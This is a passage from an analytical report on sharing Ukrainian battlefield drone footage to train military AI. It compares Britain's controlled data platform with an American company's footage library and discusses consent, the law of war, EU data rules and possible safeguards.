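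The government argues that bases and critical infrastructure need protection from spying and damage, and that Britain should build the systems itself. In June 2025, for example, protesters from the group Palestine Action broke into the air base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. A guard needs to know that someone is at the fence, whatever their motive. The cable also collects less information about passers-by than a camera would, because it doesn't record faces.

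This case is strong for the perimeter of an air base, where nobody outside the staff should be digging or climbing. It is weaker along a railway, where people walk near the line for ordinary reasons, or outside a base's main gate, where a protest may be lawful. The cable can't distinguish a lawful protester from a spy, so any protection for the protester has to come from rules on where the operator monitors, how long it keeps recordings and who receives the alarms. The government hasn't published such rules for the pilot. They matter more because Sintela's method works on cable already in the ground, so extending it to new sites could be fairly cheap. The company also lists a $35 million ground-detection system for the US border among its projects, and software it improves with Ukrainian data could be useful there too, if its agreement allows that.

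### Half a million hours from Virginia

The United States had no comparable data agreement with Ukraine. The two countries signed a statement of intent in July to test and jointly produce drones, but it did not open Ukraine's data archives, DroneXL noted in late August. American developers could already apply for a large collection of video from the war, however. Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, had added the collection to its EView library in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

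The company's founder and chief executive, Peter Kant, said the collection held more than half a million hours of footage with labels for aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. At least some of the footage is thermal video. Kant said the collection was ready for approved users in the United States, Ukraine and other NATO-aligned countries, but did not say who approves them. Ukrainian developers may therefore be able to get labelled video of their own war from an American supplier. Kant expected customers to use the collection for intelligence, offensive and defensive operations and military logistics, as well as for civilian deliveries and remote sensing.

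People probably didn't draw boxes on every frame. At the labelling speed assumed earlier for OCHI's archive, labelling even one frame per second of video would take about 7,500 people one year. Enabled Intelligence presumably relied heavily on software, or attached labels to whole stretches of video. A label such as "vehicle moving" on a ten-minute clip helps someone search for footage, but is much less useful for training a detector than a box round the vehicle. Kant called the data validated and ready for training, but the reports on the set don't give the number of labelled frames or an error rate.

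Kant did not tell DefenseScoop where the footage came from or which agencies and defence customers the company works with. In *Automating Drones*, Kertai (2026) described the set as "continuous aerial video" from Ukrainian drones. If that is right, the company is unlikely to have built it from the short strike clips that military units post online. Filling 500,000 hours would take 15 million two-minute clips. The footage more likely came from an organisation that stores whole flights, or from many units that each handed over their recordings. Either could have had a legal right to supply the video and a reason to stay anonymous in wartime.

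There is no public evidence that the set came from OCHI, the Brave1 Dataroom or Avengers Labs. OCHI's archive, at four times the size, is large enough to have supplied the video, but that does not show that it did. Some headlines and articles made an official source seem more likely than it was. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) attributed the transfer to Ukraine itself, which the DefenseScoop article it cited did not support. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* described the Dataroom a few paragraphs after the American set but did not claim a link. Hubina (2026), in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, also gave the Dataroom as background but noted that Kant had not disclosed the source.

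Enabled Intelligence has a large government customer, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. In 2025 the NGA gave the company a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over seven years. The contract supports the agency's part of Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery. The award shows that the US government trusts the company with sensitive labelling work, but it is not evidence that the NGA bought the Ukrainian footage or helped to obtain it.

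### How the two routes compare

| | Britain's agreement | Enabled Intelligence's library |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the transfer | Ukraine's president signed the declaration. The detailed access terms are not public. | Unknown |
| Whether the data leaves Ukraine's control | Avengers Labs frames stay on the platform, though trained models can leave with permission. The location of the cable project's data is unclear. | An American company holds the footage. Any conditions from its supplier are unknown. |
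| What uses are barred | Companies cannot download the dataset. The declaration contains no list of forbidden applications. | Only approved users may have the data. No list of forbidden applications is public. |
| What Ukraine receives | British expertise and joint projects, with no known payment | No known payment to the state, though Ukrainian users may apply |
| What an outsider can check | The declaration, the names of the pilot companies and the government's stated aims | The company's statements and the existence of its NGA contract |

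Britain's route is much better on authority and control. If a British company misuses the platform, Ukraine can cut it off, and members of the British parliament can question the minister responsible. With the American library, outsiders don't know whether anyone in Ukraine has a contractual right to object, or whether anyone removed coordinates from the footage or delayed its release, as Ukraine's ministry does for British companies. Drone video often shows the aircraft's position on screen, and old footage can still reveal where crews launch from.

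Official approval does less to determine how the data is used. The use most likely to surprise a Ukrainian soldier, a sensor that detects protesters in Britain, came through the government route, while most of the uses Kant named are ordinary military ones. Britain announced its project, so people can object before the system spreads to railways or prisons, but customers of Enabled Intelligence could build something similar without announcing it publicly.

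The American library may also weaken Ukraine's bargaining position. A British company that fails to get a place on Avengers Labs, or dislikes its terms, could apply to Enabled Intelligence instead, because Britain is in NATO. How many would do so depends on how well the footage is labelled and how old it is, though even older video might be good enough for detecting tanks and artillery.

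## Consent, law and the case for and against sharing

Hardly anyone disputes that Ukraine may film the troops attacking it. It is less clear whether self-defence also justifies using the footage to train other countries' and companies' systems. Ukrainian interceptors, a British drone swarm and a footstep sensor outside a prison might all rely on data from this war, but self-defence is a much better argument for using it in the interceptors than in the prison sensor.

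### The case for sharing

Officials in Kyiv treat sharing the footage as part of Ukraine's defence. Ukraine can't match Russia's output of shells and missiles, but it has years of combat video, and its allies have the means to develop tools from it. Ukraine calls this exchange a "win-win", UNITED24 Media reported. If it works, Ukrainian soldiers get better drones sooner, and a drone that recognises its target more reliably may also hit fewer civilians. Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, praised Ukraine in Techdirt in July 2026 for sharing what it knows about the enemy "openly and by rule".

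Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) make a diplomatic argument for sharing in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*. Ukraine depends on far stronger partners, so a threat to withhold its data outright would not be credible. But it can share the data as part of a continuing relationship that partners would lose something by leaving. American and Israeli combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, so it is a poor substitute for data from a conventional war with heavy drone use. Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that synthetic data is improving quickly, and that Ukraine could drive partners to alternatives if it restricts access too much.

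This is a good argument for a locked platform with a steady supply of new frames. It is a weak argument for a collection like Enabled Intelligence's, which an American company already holds and Ukraine may be unable to withdraw. The support Ukraine would receive in return is also uncertain, since Britain's declaration is not binding and has no known funding.

Finally, the state has authority over its own military records. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe, who study how defence organisations should use battlefield data for AI, note that government defence agencies historically collected and managed most of this data. Governments have long passed reconnaissance photographs to allies without asking the people in them. That precedent fits sharing with an allied army well, but it gives less support for sharing with a company that wants to build a product and sell it to any willing buyer.

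### The people in the video

Enemy soldiers would refuse consent to being filmed, the dead cannot give it, and a drone crew cannot interrupt a reconnaissance flight to ask passing civilians. The law of war doesn't require their consent. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit the measures needed to obtain information about the enemy and the country. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A drone camera is often the best way to do that, so a ban on filming without consent would leave civilians less safe.

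These rules justify filming by its purpose, and a new purpose needs its own justification. Manuel Herranz wrote in *Battlefield Data for AI* that "military necessity at the point of collection is not a perpetual commercial license". He founded Pangeanic, which sells training data and could gain from rules that burden less careful competitors. His essay draws on the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in 2004 that privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit the setting it came from. On this view, a transfer can be wrong even when the original collection was lawful. Herranz gives the example of a thermal detector that finds people under foliage, which rescuers could use to look for a missing child and a border force could use to track migrants.

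Supporters of sharing can reply that a detector learns what people look like from 200 metres up, not who they are, and that an individual loses little by being one of a million examples. That is convincing for footage of a tank or a distant figure, but less so for strike video that shows a man's face in the last seconds of his life, and which strangers then view and label for a commercial product.

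The larger problem with relying on consent is that the people most at risk from reuse of the footage are often not in it. A migrant whom a border drone finds in 2028 never appeared in the Ukrainian video, and neither did the protesters whom Britain's fibre-optic pilot is meant to detect. Consent from everyone in the footage would not protect them, so they need limits on what the finished system may do.

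Ukraine has its own reason to want people in such footage to be treated decently. Russia's training platform, which Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) also covered, presumably holds video of Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. Russia might well ignore any standard Ukraine adopted, but Ukraine could hardly demand that Russia treat these people decently without following the same standard itself.

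### The crews

Drone crews have little more say over the footage than the people they film. They fly under orders, and armies normally treat what soldiers record on duty as state property. A soldier can accept that and still think the benefits should come back to Ukraine, which is roughly the complaint the serviceman Valerii Markus made about the Palantir platform. He spoke for himself, and other soldiers may be glad to share the footage with allies if they get better drones in return.

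The points scheme already gives units something for their video. Bender and Kanderske's *The Amazon of Drone Warfare* describes DELTA and Brave1 as platforms that "economize and gamify media practices". But the scheme awards points for confirmed hits, and Fedorov's account of it did not mention any payment when a foreign company later trains on the recording. The new rules on state-owned intellectual property reserve at least a quarter of a licence fee for inventors, but a pilot whose video helped to train a model is unlikely to count as one.

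The argument from orders also holds only when the state shares the footage. A commander who connected a drone feed to the non-profit OCHI in 2022 wanted to see the battlefield and probably didn't think about licensing the footage abroad. If individual units supplied the footage in Enabled Intelligence's collection, their right to do so depends on permissions that nobody has made public.

### The Ukrainian public

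The public can agree to sharing only through its institutions, and the government alone has made most of the decisions so far. Resolution No. 310 is a Cabinet decision, so parliament did not have to vote on it. A treaty giving a foreign state access would probably need parliament's approval, but the resolution also allows an access agreement, which probably would not. Ukrainian law bars national elections under martial law, so voters lack their usual way to reject a policy. They can still protest, as Fedorov's supporters did over his dismissal.

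Citizens can read the resolution, the British declaration and the ministry's announcements, but not the access agreements or the Palantir contract. Members of parliament can question ministers and may learn more in closed session. State auditors can track public money, but exchanging free access for expertise involves few payments.

Outside firms, all of them major, audit the security of the ministry's platform every year, and the platform follows guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to UNITED24 Media. Such an audit can establish whether a developer could copy the frames, but it isn't designed to cover whether the ministry should have licensed that developer, and for what purposes.

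A detailed agreement might reveal to Russia what Ukraine's partners are building, which is a good reason to keep technical annexes secret in wartime but a much weaker reason to withhold the permitted uses, the price, or who owns the finished model. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) warn in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that governments' growing reliance on defence firms is eroding accountability. Publishing those three terms would be an easy way to limit the damage.

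### The law of war

The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war against "insults and public curiosity". A soldier who is still fighting is not a prisoner, so the rule does not apply to most strike footage, but it can apply to video of people who have surrendered. Training on a locked platform exposes a prisoner's image to far fewer people than posting it on social media. The ministry could reduce the exposure further by removing recognisable prisoners from the footage before annotators see it.

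The First Geneva Convention requires warring parties to search for the dead, protect their bodies from robbery and record details that could help identify them. A video frame with a time and coordinates may be the only record of where a missing soldier fell. According to Herranz, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards protecting personal data in armed conflict as part of safeguarding people's lives, integrity and dignity. Neither convention mentions training software on footage, so lawyers have to apply these duties by analogy.

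Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Ukraine and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, though it reviews weapons under its own rules. Training data can affect the result of a review, even though the review doesn't cover how the weapon's makers obtained it. It is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If annotators labelled every human figure "infantry", a detector may find a wounded man as readily as an armed one. A reviewer would want to know how many frames show people surrendering and how those people are labelled. British companies can't download the Avengers Labs dataset, so British reviewers may have to depend on their own tests and on what Ukraine's ministry agrees to show them.

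### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Data-protection law comes closest to addressing reuse, because it includes purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one without a new justification. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains this principle but covers only living people who can be identified, which excludes the dead and probably most people who appear only as distant silhouettes. It also leaves national security to the member states. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations set aside most data-protection principles where defence or national security requires it, and Ukraine's own law allows restrictions for national security.

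A company in the EU that trained a civilian product on recognisable faces would face more legal difficulty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in 2024 that a model is not anonymous just because it no longer displays the original records. Regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. A small detector that outputs only boxes and object labels would often count as anonymous, in which case the GDPR would largely not apply to the model itself.

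The EU AI Act instead regulates how a system is used. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it. If someone later uses the same system for civilian, humanitarian, policing or public security purposes, the Act applies, and that user must ensure the system complies. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires developers to manage the quality of their training data. This includes its origin, its labelling and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. A developer who didn't know the source of half a million hours of video would struggle to meet that requirement.

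However, many civilian uses would not be high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that border authorities use to detect people, so it would probably cover Herranz's thermal detector if it were used at a border. An alarm that only reports footsteps beside a railway might fall outside the list, and the Act doesn't apply to a sensor on a British railway in any case. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control.

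### A "Wild West" or a patchwork

In a September 2026 essay, published in Japanese by MIT Technology Review as *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, Cory Alpert called the trade in Ukrainian drone data a "Wild West" marketplace. Alpert acknowledged that selling access is a quick way for a country at war to gain money and partners. The practice also has precedents, such as the American drones over Syria and Yemen that collected data used to help develop the semi-autonomous military hardware of the late 2010s. The difference now, in Alpert's view, is that many more outsiders can use such data. Other countries will probably copy Ukraine, and Alpert argued that the states and companies involved should fill the legal gap together rather than leave regulation to a country fighting for its existence. Lamensch, in *AI at War*, went further and called the data-driven battlefield "governed, for now, by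 no one".

Herranz replies that the existing laws are a patchwork, not a vacuum, and this is clearly right for the state platforms. Part of Alpert's evidence is that more than 100 companies and the British government have access, but access is controlled in both cases. The companies use the Brave1 Dataroom, which screens its users, and Britain uses Avengers Labs, which has eligibility rules, a ban on extraction and export controls.

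Different rules apply to a frame of footage at each stage of its use, and they leave gaps. The law of war covers the flight when a crew films a man at a tree line. Resolution No. 310 covers the frame while a company trains on it, and export control applies when the finished detector is exported. After that, the partner's contract may restrict the detector's use. But if the partner uses the detector to label its own video, and another company trains a border-surveillance product on those labels, the product contains no Ukrainian frames or weights. It would then be hard to show that any Ukrainian condition still applied. Herranz calls this laundering provenance "one generation later".

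Alpert's phrase describes the private market better. American export rules may limit which foreigners can use Enabled Intelligence's library, but no law has so far led the company to tell the public where its video came from.

### Footage as evidence

Some of this video may show war crimes, by Russian forces or possibly by Ukrainian ones. Preparing it for training can make it less useful as evidence. Engineers crop and compress images and discard near-duplicate frames. A court may need those frames, because the second before a strike can show whether a soldier had raised his hands. Anonymisation deletes the coordinates and time that would connect the scene to a particular attack.

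The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published the Berkeley Protocol to guide investigators who use material from the internet. Herranz applies its logic to drone footage, which the protocol does not directly cover. Investigators should save the original file before anyone alters it, log everyone who handles it, and compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so a court can later check that the file is the one investigators saved. The training team can then use or alter a copy freely.

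Storing the complete original videos should be feasible. Even if each of the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs came from a different 20-minute flight, the originals would total about 1.7 million hours, less than OCHI had already stored by 2024. Deciding who may open them is harder. Footage that could help convict a Russian commander might also embarrass a Ukrainian one, and the ministry that runs the training programme has an interest in both outcomes. Prosecutors or another body outside the ministry would be better custodians. According to lawyers' summaries, the published rules for Avengers Labs do not require anyone to check footage for evidence before it enters training.

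### Proposed remedies

Herranz proposes duties modelled on the OECD's guidance for minerals from conflict zones, under which companies should trace their supplies, submit to independent audits and report publicly. The comparison is imperfect because data, unlike minerals, can be copied endlessly. But mineral auditors focus on smelters because a few of them handle much of the ore, and labelling companies and training platforms hold a similar position in the supply of war footage.

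The easiest remedy to introduce would be a provenance record for each dataset, showing who collected it, under what authority, and who has held it since. A supplier with a good reason for secrecy could show the record to a regulator or an accredited auditor and publish only the general type of source. The US government could require such records from Enabled Intelligence as a condition of purchase, without a new law. Herranz also suggests adding a category for conflict data to the training summaries that the AI Act requires from makers of general-purpose models. That requirement would not cover most of the systems discussed here, because a small tank detector is not a general-purpose model.

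Limits on use that apply wherever the model goes would do more to protect the people affected by its reuse. A licence could forbid using the model for policing or migration control, or require a new legal review before any civilian use. It could also bind foreign users to Ukraine's own restrictions. The Defence Ministry's rules require a person to verify a target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, but no published term obliges a foreign licensee to do the same. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told the outlet that such human checks are largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, a licence that only requires a human check would achieve little, and forbidding specific uses would be more useful.

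Retrained models are hard to trace, so enforcement is the weak point, as it is for Ukraine's arms-export rules. The best time to check is probably at purchase. A prison service or railway company can refuse to buy a sensor unless the supplier documents the data used to train it, whereas Ukraine would have trouble learning of the sale. Ukraine also couldn't easily withdraw its data from a finished model, because machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data, is still unreliable.

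Independent audits would make both remedies more credible if they covered licences and uses as well as computer security. The auditors would need access to secret agreements and should answer to someone other than the ministry that signs those agreements. A public report could give the number of licences, the permitted uses and any breaches without describing any weapons.

Revenue sharing is the most politically attractive idea and needs the most careful design. Herranz warns that paying for footage by the hour, or for unusual combat conditions, would make violence more valuable to the seller. Ukraine's points scheme already rewards units for documented strikes, and a cash price per clip would add to that incentive. A share of the income from finished products would not depend on how much new fighting crews film, and could pay for reconstruction or care for wounded soldiers. It would also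 give Ukraine a reason to approve profitable civilian uses that an independent reviewer might refuse, so the body that receives the money should not also grant permission.
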